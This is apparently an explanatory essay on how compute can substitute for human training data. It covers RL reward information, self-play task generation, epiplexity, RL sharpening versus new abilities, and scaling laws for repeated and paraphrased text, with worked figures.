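Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks can give a model very little feedback for the amount of text it generates. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a difficult agent task may take over a million tokens of output. If the verifier returns only pass or fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. Pretraining, by contrast, provides a right answer for every token. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks gains roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

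The arithmetic is sound, but bits of feedback are a poor measure of improvement. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts produced at most 5.3 million bits of information about accuracy, or less than a megabyte. Yet its AIME score rose fivefold, with perhaps 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. So little feedback can be enough because it only has to select among solutions that the model already writes. The estimate is a better guide to how compute requirements will change. As tasks get longer, each bit takes more tokens, which gives developers a reason to use graders that return more than one bit, as Xiaomi does.

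### Models that invent their own tasks

In all of these systems, the tasks came from outside the model being trained. Other methods have a model write the tasks too, which makes the process more like self-play. This model, the proposer, needs a reward for writing useful questions, and the group calculation suggests that the most useful questions are those the solver gets right only some of the time.

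*Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, applies this to short computer programs. A single language model proposes the tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter does the checking. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and picks the input 5. The interpreter runs it and gets 11. This yields three kinds of task:

- given the program and the input 5, predict the output;
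- given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it;
- given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

The reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails. A task solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns nothing. Trained without outside questions, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests. It gained about 15 points in mathematics, even though it practiced only on code. The code interpreter's answers are as reliable as the rules of Go, but they cover only questions that can be written as programs.

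*R-Zero*, also from 2025, by Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of the same model and uses no interpreter. One copy writes mathematics questions and the other solves them. The writer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. This training raised the scores of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning.

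The questions have to get harder to stay useful, but this makes the majority vote less reliable. Over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 percent. By then more than a third of the answers used for scoring were wrong, and the training rewarded the solver for repeating them. Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment had a milder form of this problem and needed a second filter for errors that all copies of the model shared.

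*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* extends the idea to requests that have no single right answer. One model plays both sides of a game, writing instructions meant to be hard and then answering them, while a separate reward model scores the answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, improved on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding without further data. Only this last stage is "data-free", since both models had learned from data beforehand.

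Successors in 2026 mostly aim for stronger verification or a wider range of tasks. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, by Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, uses formal verification, as AlphaProof does. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) works on long tasks and divides the reward into parts that a program can verify separately, which also eases the shortage of feedback per token. *G-Zero* (2026) targets open-ended writing. It describes methods that replace the external verifier with a reward from the model itself, such as the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. According to the paper, such training still needs filtering to avoid model collapse.

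All these language models are first pretrained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) use no human text and train two networks from random weights. A generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program, and a learner predicts the bytes that the programs output. Running a program produces the correct bytes, so the learner's predictions can be checked without error. Because every byte has a right answer, the learner has something to learn from at the very start, as AlphaGo Zero did.

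Cowsik and Dolev then tested the learner on several collections of natural data that neither network had seen. Its prediction error fell in a regular way as self-play used more compute. Natural data presumably shares some general patterns with the output of programs, such as repetition and nesting. It also contains names, dates and the meanings of words, which a program would produce only by accident. Cowsik and Dolev call the work an initial proof of concept.

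## Can computation create information that was not there before?

Computation can give a learner something new to learn, because every real learner has limited compute. Cowsik and Dolev's learner got better at predicting natural data by training only on the output of computer programs, and AlphaZero became superhuman at three games from little more than their rules. Two basic results in information theory seem to imply that neither system had anything to learn, because computation only rearranges existing information. Both results are correct, but they describe an observer with unlimited compute.

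### Two results that seem to rule it out

The first result is the data processing inequality. Suppose a camera takes a blurred photograph of a number plate and a program sharpens it. The program works only from the photograph, so the sharpened picture can't contain more information about the plate than the photograph did. In general, if a source *W* gives rise to data *X*, and someone turns *X* into *Y* without going back to *W*, then

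*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The second result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random, because a short program can compute them. Most strings have no such short program, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. Running a string through a program raises its complexity by at most the length of that program, plus a small constant.

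The trained weights of a self-play system contain little information if information is measured by the length of the shortest program that prints them. The rules of Go, the learning algorithm and the random seed fit into a short program that prints the weights if it runs long enough. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has about 46 million weights in its main layers, or 184 megabytes at four bytes each. If the program takes up one megabyte, the weights contain at most about one megabyte of information by this measure, and the 40 days of self-play added nothing to that total. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) regard the conclusion that AlphaZero learned next to nothing as clearly wrong, and look for the assumption that leads to it.

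### An observer with limited compute

Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited compute. To that observer, the rules of Go and the best move in every position are the same information, because it can work out the moves from the rules. Similarly, 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97, so anyone who knows the number gains no information in Shannon's sense from being told the factors. Finding them still takes some work, and if the primes had a thousand digits each, no publicly known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

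Random number generators show the same gap. A good one stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string contains almost as many unpredictable bits as it has digits to any such program, although its Shannon entropy is no greater than the length of the seed. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that secure generators exist. The information that computation creates here is noise, which is useless for training.

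To separate noise from structure, Finzi and colleagues consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the possible datasets within a time limit *T*. They choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's **epiplexity**, the structure that a learner with this much compute can extract, and the second is the data's **time-bounded entropy**, what remains unpredictable to that learner.

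Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 900,000 bits of a dataset unexplained, and a 50,000-bit program leaves 800,000. The longer program gives the smaller total, 850,000 bits against 901,000, so the dataset's epiplexity is that program's length, 50,000 bits, and its time-bounded entropy is the 800,000 bits left unexplained. A third program might leave only 400,000 bits unexplained, but it doesn't count if it exceeds the time limit. Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity because no program predicts them better than one that gives heads and tails equal odds. A string of alternating digits also has almost none, because a tiny program explains all of it.

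*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, applies the definition to mathematics. A short program could list every theorem that Lean accepts by trying all possible strings and running the checker on each, so the whole collection has low Kolmogorov complexity. With limited compute, this method is impractical, and a longer program that stores reusable pieces of mathematics works better. Epiplexity measures that extra length.

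Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the gap between the network's prediction error at each training step and its final error, then adds up these gaps. If the data is noise, the error never falls, and if the data is trivial, the error falls at once, so both give a small total. If the data has a lot of learnable structure, the error keeps falling for a long time, so the total is large. This method is partly heuristic, but a more rigorous one ranks datasets similarly, though it takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller.

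### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, all 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. The experiment compared three of them.

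| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New value under rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random and applied one rule 48 times. They repeated this with new random rows until they had 100 million tokens for each rule, and trained language models to predict each final row from its starting row.

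- **Rule 15** produced little of either kind of information. Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the starting pattern simply reappears 48 places to the right. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn.
- **Rule 30** produced only noise. The models' prediction error never fell, so the time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be and the epiplexity was close to zero.
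- **Rule 54** produced both. Its rows contain patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, and the models kept improving as they used more compute.

All three datasets took the same amount of computation to make, 64 × 48 = 3,072 table lookups per example, and rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight outputs. Equal compute can therefore produce worthless or valuable training data, depending on the program, so the total FLOP used to make a dataset doesn't show whether the data is valuable.

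The amount of structure also depends on the learner. In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues had a network work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little compute, it did worse than a network that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of compute, it apparently learned the rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly because a short program could now explain all the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the same drop can happen if someone gives the learner the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, since simulating the world from the laws of physics would take far too much compute.

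A learner may need a more complicated program than the one that made its data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story, a model has to infer it from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues. The researchers built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gives the chance of each symbol following another. They showed the model only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when they hid part of the table than when they hid all or none of it.

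The data processing inequality still applies to information about the outside world. If no document states or implies how much solar power California produced in 2019, rewriting the documents cannot recover the figure. Computation can work out the consequences of what a system already has. In Go, the rules determine all of those consequences, but most questions about the world also depend on facts that somebody has to observe.

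### Structure that doesn't help

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure the data contains, whatever that structure is about, so higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do better at a particular task. In one experiment, they trained models on the same chess games written in two orders, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the position came about, and this order had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

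Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two datasets to show that a measure of structure can favor the one less useful for a later task. The first had elaborate repeating patterns but rarely contained the clue needed for the task. The second had simpler patterns and nearly always contained the clue. Li's score ranked the first dataset higher in all three training runs, but the second led to better results on the task in two of them. The score essentially measured how well the model predicted its data, so trivial data would score very well. Because this score isn't epiplexity, the experiment doesn't refute Finzi and colleagues' measure, though it supports their own warning.

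The theory also proves less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues show that datasets with unlimited epiplexity exist, but their proof guarantees only that it grows with the logarithm of the dataset's length, which is very slow. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from training networks, and some of it is encouraging. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses predicted gains in epiplexity to choose and generate training data, and reports better results on unfamiliar tasks than earlier methods achieved. This is a stronger test than the original experiments, which measured epiplexity afterwards.

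### New abilities or better aim?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks raises the same question for language models. A model that trains on its own successful rollouts may acquire new abilities, or it may only become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers often call the second possibility sharpening.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@*k*, which gives a model *k* attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows which problems the model can solve given many attempts.

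Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the base model, before reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Average accuracy has risen from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the trained model solves only A, while the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent.

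Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On mathematics problems, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

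With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, where code has to pass every test. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, as we would expect if training had only made solutions the base model could already produce more common.

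By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Those solutions introduced methods from outside the model, while reinforcement learning could select only from the model's own attempts.

Later work partly contradicts this by showing that reinforcement learning need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. Bangera and Gupta still call the effect sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems.

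*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that much of a small Qwen model's improvement in a short training run came from learning the expected answer format. The researchers selected 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did produce a modest but real improvement in reasoning. GSM8K is a poor test of new abilities because it has so few problems that a base model can't solve.

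*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end. The paper interprets them as new reasoning behaviour created by training. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't have reached the same answers in some other way.

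*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a resolution. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Raising the success rate for each step to 70 percent gives 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Training that only improves single steps can therefore enable a model to solve a problem it almost never solved before. The paper adds that training for the highest average reward favours common kinds of problem over rare ones, which could explain why Yue and colleagues' models became unable to solve some problems they could solve before training.

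A base model can solve a five-step problem through repeated attempts, since a 0.24 percent success rate per attempt gives it a 46 percent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the model's success rate from one in 29 billion attempts to about one in 1,250. At that point it makes little practical difference whether we call the result sharpening or a new ability.

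The same is true of Go. An untrained network that plays random moves could in principle produce any game, including a superhuman one. With about 200 legal moves to choose from, it would play a given sequence of 100 moves roughly once in 10²³⁰ attempts. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned nothing either, if the standard is what a network could produce in unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and limit their tests to practical numbers of attempts. Their result is best read as a finding about compute. For these models and problems, a few hundred attempts by the base model covered as much as reinforcement learning did. They leave open whether much more training would change this. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, while the model Xiaomi trained in 2026 had a trillion.

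### How much information a reward contains

When software tests check a model's code, the result follows entirely from the code and the tests. An observer with unlimited compute would learn nothing from it. A real model can't foresee the result, so it can learn something, but not much. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward contains on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

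bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.47 at 10 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts the upper limit on information gained in pretraining at about 16 bits per token at the start, when the next token could be almost anything, and estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training, when the model can predict much of the text. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens to earn one reward gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the 3-bit estimate. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a smaller ratio of about 1,000 for attempts that are thousands of tokens long.

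Thinking Machines also tested whether the small amount of information shows up in practice. It froze the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning on math problems, this worked as well as training the whole model. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, which the add-on had enough capacity to store. When the researchers trained on written examples instead, small add-ons fell behind full training as the amount of data grew.

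*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits RL provides are more useful because they all concern success at the task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining helps it predict text, and only some of that helps with any given task. The Oxford Martin essay partly agrees but suggests that the gains may be narrow, with models improving much less on tasks outside their training. R1-Zero fits that pattern, since it is strong in mathematics but weak at following instructions.

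The result of a Go game gives at most one bit of information, so AlphaGo Zero got at most 4.9 million bits from the results of the 4.9 million games in its three-day run. That is slightly less than R1-Zero could get from its 5.3 million rewards. AlphaGo Zero got around this shortage by also learning from the search probabilities for every position. These probabilities were new information only to a learner that couldn't calculate them in a single forward pass.

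### When self-play stops teaching

If a learner can only use structure within its reach, a system that makes its own tasks has to keep producing such structure. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference. Tasks that are too easy contain almost nothing to learn, like the output of rule 15, and tasks that are too hard look like noise to the model, as rule 30's output did. Self-play improves a model only while its tasks fall between these extremes, so the tasks have to change as the model does.

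Language models often fail to keep improving through self-play. Liu and colleagues cite reports that systems such as R-Zero peak early and then get worse, and that the proposer in Absolute Zero tends to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. Winning a game of Go in self-play always requires beating an equally strong opponent, but nothing guarantees that the questions a model writes for itself will be as challenging.

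Liu and colleagues estimated the epiplexity, or learnable information, of coding tasks like those in Absolute Zero. Tasks that asked a model to write a program from example inputs and outputs contained much more of it than tasks that asked the model to predict an output or find an input. Tasks from stronger proposers also contained more. As the solver got larger, the amount first rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to large models memorising the answers. Over many rounds of self-play, the learnable information fluctuated widely instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

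They recommend three changes:

- use each improvement in the solver to improve the proposer and the verifier as well;
- give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks get richer;
- have the system look for outside material, such as documents, that suits its current weaknesses.

The experiments were small and diagnosed the failure without testing the three remedies together. Liu and colleagues also caution that epiplexity "isn't yet widely validated" and can't replace tests of accuracy, since a model may learn structure that doesn't help with its task. Their case for outside material doesn't depend on the exact measure, though. A closed system can only work out the consequences of what its weights and verifier already contain, and with a fixed model and fixed compute, it will eventually run out of consequences it can reach.

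## At what rate can compute replace human data?

Compute can replace some human data until a system runs out of consequences it can reach. The exchange rate is the compute needed to replace a given amount of human data at equal performance. Nobody has found a single figure for it. In experiments with text, replacing one human token has taken from slightly more than one repeated token to about 39 generated ones. With most methods, additional compute eventually replaces almost no human data.

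### The error that only data can reduce

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the model's prediction error. As in the 6*ND* rule, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, with each token seen once. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data.

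A larger model shrinks the second term and leaves the third, the data term, unchanged. With the published values *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the data term is 410.7/(10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.34, at 100 billion tokens and about 0.18 at a trillion.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated these coefficients using 240 of the original results, recovered from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 paper's charts. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. With the new values, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.3658, the data term is about 0.20 at 100 billion tokens and 0.085 at a trillion.

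Under the newer numbers, a shortage of data is less damaging, but a larger model still can't fully make up for it. By this formula, a model with 28 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would match an infinitely large model trained on 100 billion tokens.

### Adding generated text to the formula

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extend the formula to text that a developer derives from human text by repeating or paraphrasing it:

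*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D* + η*G*)^β.

*G* is the number of derived tokens, and η (eta) is the fraction of a new human token that each one is worth. If η is 1, derived text is as good as new human text, and if η is 0, it is useless.

Qin and colleagues leave out the compute that generates the paraphrases, but an exchange rate has to include it. Training on one token takes 6*N* FLOP. If the generator has *M* parameters and writes *k* tokens for every one the developer keeps, generation adds 2*kM*. Replacing one human token takes 1/η generated tokens, so the exchange rate is

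(6*N* + 2*kM*)/η FLOP per human token.

This example uses invented values. A developer has 100 billion human tokens and a generator with 10 billion parameters, keeps all of the generator's output, and finds each generated token to be worth half a human one. The developer could generate 200 billion tokens, equivalent to another 100 billion human ones, and train on them as well as the original text. Or it could use the same compute to train a larger model on the original text alone. The table applies Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients to two starting sizes.

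| | 10-billion-parameter model | 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, FLOP per human token | 160 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Compute for the extra text | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Error removed by the extra text | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Error removed by a larger model instead | 0.058 | 0.023 |

For the smaller model, compute should first go toward increasing its size. The larger model is already big enough to have eliminated most of the error that size can remove, so generating training text for it is a better use of compute.

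Buying human text would save the compute used for generation and half of the extra training, or 100 billion FLOP per human token for the smaller model and 640 billion for the larger. If a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is in the range that R1-Zero's training implies, generating text is cheaper than buying it when a billion suitable human tokens cost more than about $500 for the smaller model or $3,200 for the larger.

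All of this assumes that η stays at one half however much text the developer generates. In practice it falls.

### Repeating the same text

Repeating existing data needs no generator, so it is the simplest way to trade compute for data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured its effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using more than 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its prediction error was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

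They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

effective data = *U* + *U* · *R\** · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**)).

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R\** is a constant, estimated at about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, 16 passes 10.5 times and 40 passes 14.9 times. The value never exceeds 16 times, however many passes the model makes. The first few repeats therefore replace human text almost one for one, but by the fortieth pass it takes about 13 repeated tokens to match one fresh token.

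Getting the most out of a small dataset can take far more compute than usual. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results by using 20 to 60 times the usual model size and 20 to 60 times the usual number of passes over the data, which took about 7,000 times the compute.

Their formula also can't describe a model that gets worse with more repetition, as happened in some of their runs. Such a model overfits, which means it memorises its training text at the expense of predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this. The revised formula implies that beyond some point, compute is better spent on a larger model than on further passes over the data. The size of the penalty depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which discourages large weights as the last part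 of AlphaGo Zero's loss does, cut the penalty by about 70 percent.

Qin and colleagues tested whether *R\** is constant. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text, and calculated the value of η that would explain each model's error. For both kinds of text, *R\** depended on the size of the model and of the human collection. The table gives the maximum value of derived text under their fitted formula, as a multiple of the human text. It assumes 20 human tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio when fresh text is plentiful.

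| Parameters | Human tokens | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The decline seems to come from the larger collection of human text rather than the larger model. In the fitted formula, if the amount of human text stays fixed, *R\** for repetition hardly changes with model size, and for paraphrasing it rises slightly. Ten times as much human text cuts the maximum for repetition by more than half, relative to the collection's size. A developer with little human text can therefore replace a larger multiple of it than a developer with a lot.

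The last row is well outside the tested range and may be too pessimistic. For Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, the newer formula predicts that four passes raise the error by 1 to 2 percent, depending on the coefficients used for the data term, but the measured increase was 0.5 percent.

### A fixed collection and unlimited compute

A developer with more compute than text can also change the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tried the usual approach of making the model larger and repeating the text. This soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

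Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual setting, helped by making larger models reliably better. Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, also helped. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

The paper's headline result, that these methods need 5.17 times less data than the usual approach, is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as the usual approach does when given 3.75 times as much data. If each model made 16 passes through the text, as their rule for choosing settings implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 240 billion FLOP for each of the 550 million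 human tokens it saved. Training a single 1.4-billion-parameter model on one more human token takes 8.4 billion FLOP.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to run. To avoid this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original text. This single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

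More surprisingly, text written by a single 300-million-parameter model could help train a new model of the same size to outperform the original. The new model started from random weights and also trained on the human text, so this is different from further training a model on its own output. One explanation is that the new model combines what the old one learned with what it learns from a different starting point, like an ensemble of two. The group's 2026 experiments support this explanation. Combining many of these improved models gave almost the same estimated limit as combining many ordinary ones (3.32 against 3.31). Text rephrased by a larger outside model lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so it added something that ensembling did not.

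The 2025 paper also reports a much larger data saving in mathematics. The researchers trained copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Eight copies together averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. But the single model used another group's standard settings. With 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Better settings would probably have helped the 73-billion-token model too.

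Kim and colleagues predict that their data savings will persist with larger datasets, because error falls at a similar rate under all three of their training methods as the dataset grows. They tested this with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Trinity Large's training mix is more than 10,000 times larger.

### What a generated token is worth

The number of generated tokens needed to replace one human token depends heavily on how the generator uses the original documents. In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, rephrasing each document 32 times produced about 3.7 billion tokens in total and replaced 96 million human tokens, or about 39 generated tokens for each human one. Inserting explanations between the parts of a document took only about 14. Generation alone, with an 8-billion-parameter model, took roughly 620 billion FLOP per human token replaced with rephrasing and 220 billion with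 explanations.

Simple rephrasing had almost stopped helping by then, so further versions would have worsened its average rate. The gains from joining the versions together or inserting explanations were still growing. All three methods helped more when the model being trained was five times larger, which fits the finding that a shortage of text matters more than model size.

Yu and Xiong give the most complete cost figures. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 2.2 billion human tokens and rewritten versions of them. Its average score on nine benchmarks matched that expected of a model trained on about 57 billion different human tokens. Training the rewriting models and generating the text took 118 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. Training the model itself took another 496 hours, but training on human text would have taken about as long because the model processed about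 57 billion tokens. Rewriting therefore added only about two chip-hours per billion human tokens replaced, or $4 at $2 per hour.

That rate holds for the average of the nine benchmarks, but results on individual benchmarks differ widely. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model trained on rewritten text scored 49.2 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for a model trained on human text without repetition and 45.9 percent for one trained on repeated text. Rewriting therefore closed only about half of the gap between repeated and unrepeated text. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the model trained on rewritten text beat the one trained on unrepeated human text by 5 points, probably because much of the rewritten text consisted of questions and answers.

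Using an outside generator added little to the gain. In a smaller experiment, Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, trained only on the limited collection and then on a set of instruction examples. Its rewritten text was worth 4.8 times as much as repetition, compared with 5.2 times for the outside generator. However, models trained on much more text still scored the rewrites for quality and faithfulness. Training the generator to rewrite mattered more than where it came from. When the outside generator was prompted to do the same two kinds of rewriting without this training, its text was worth only 2.1 times as much as repetition.

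The rate also depends on the quality of the human text, because poor text takes much less compute to replace than good text. In Kang and colleagues' mixtures of rephrased text and unfiltered web text, each rephrased token was worth more than a web token, so η was above 1.

### Comparing prices in dollars

Some human data consists of judgments, such as the preference data that developers often use to finish training a chatbot. Each example is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same amount of money buys from people and from models. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30, based on payments to crowdworkers in an earlier project. An example that models both wrote and labelled cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries.

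The study trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers. Synthetic examples brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the results levelled off or declined. Human examples did little at that price, since $400 buys only about 300 of them. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. One model's success rate fell from 41 to 20 percent after training on 230 human examples, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover.

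Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was generally no better than spending it all on one, although every split tested put at least 95 percent of the money into human data.

These prices favour synthetic data because they cover running the generator and the labelling model but not training them, which relied on human data. The judge was a language model and may share the labelling model's preferences, which would favour synthetic data too. The judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

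### Games and agents

The rate is harder to state for Go, where self-play replaced human games altogether. Within a day, AlphaGo Zero overtook a program trained on amateur games, but nobody measured how many more human games that program would have needed to keep up. Researchers can more easily measure how different uses of compute replace each other.

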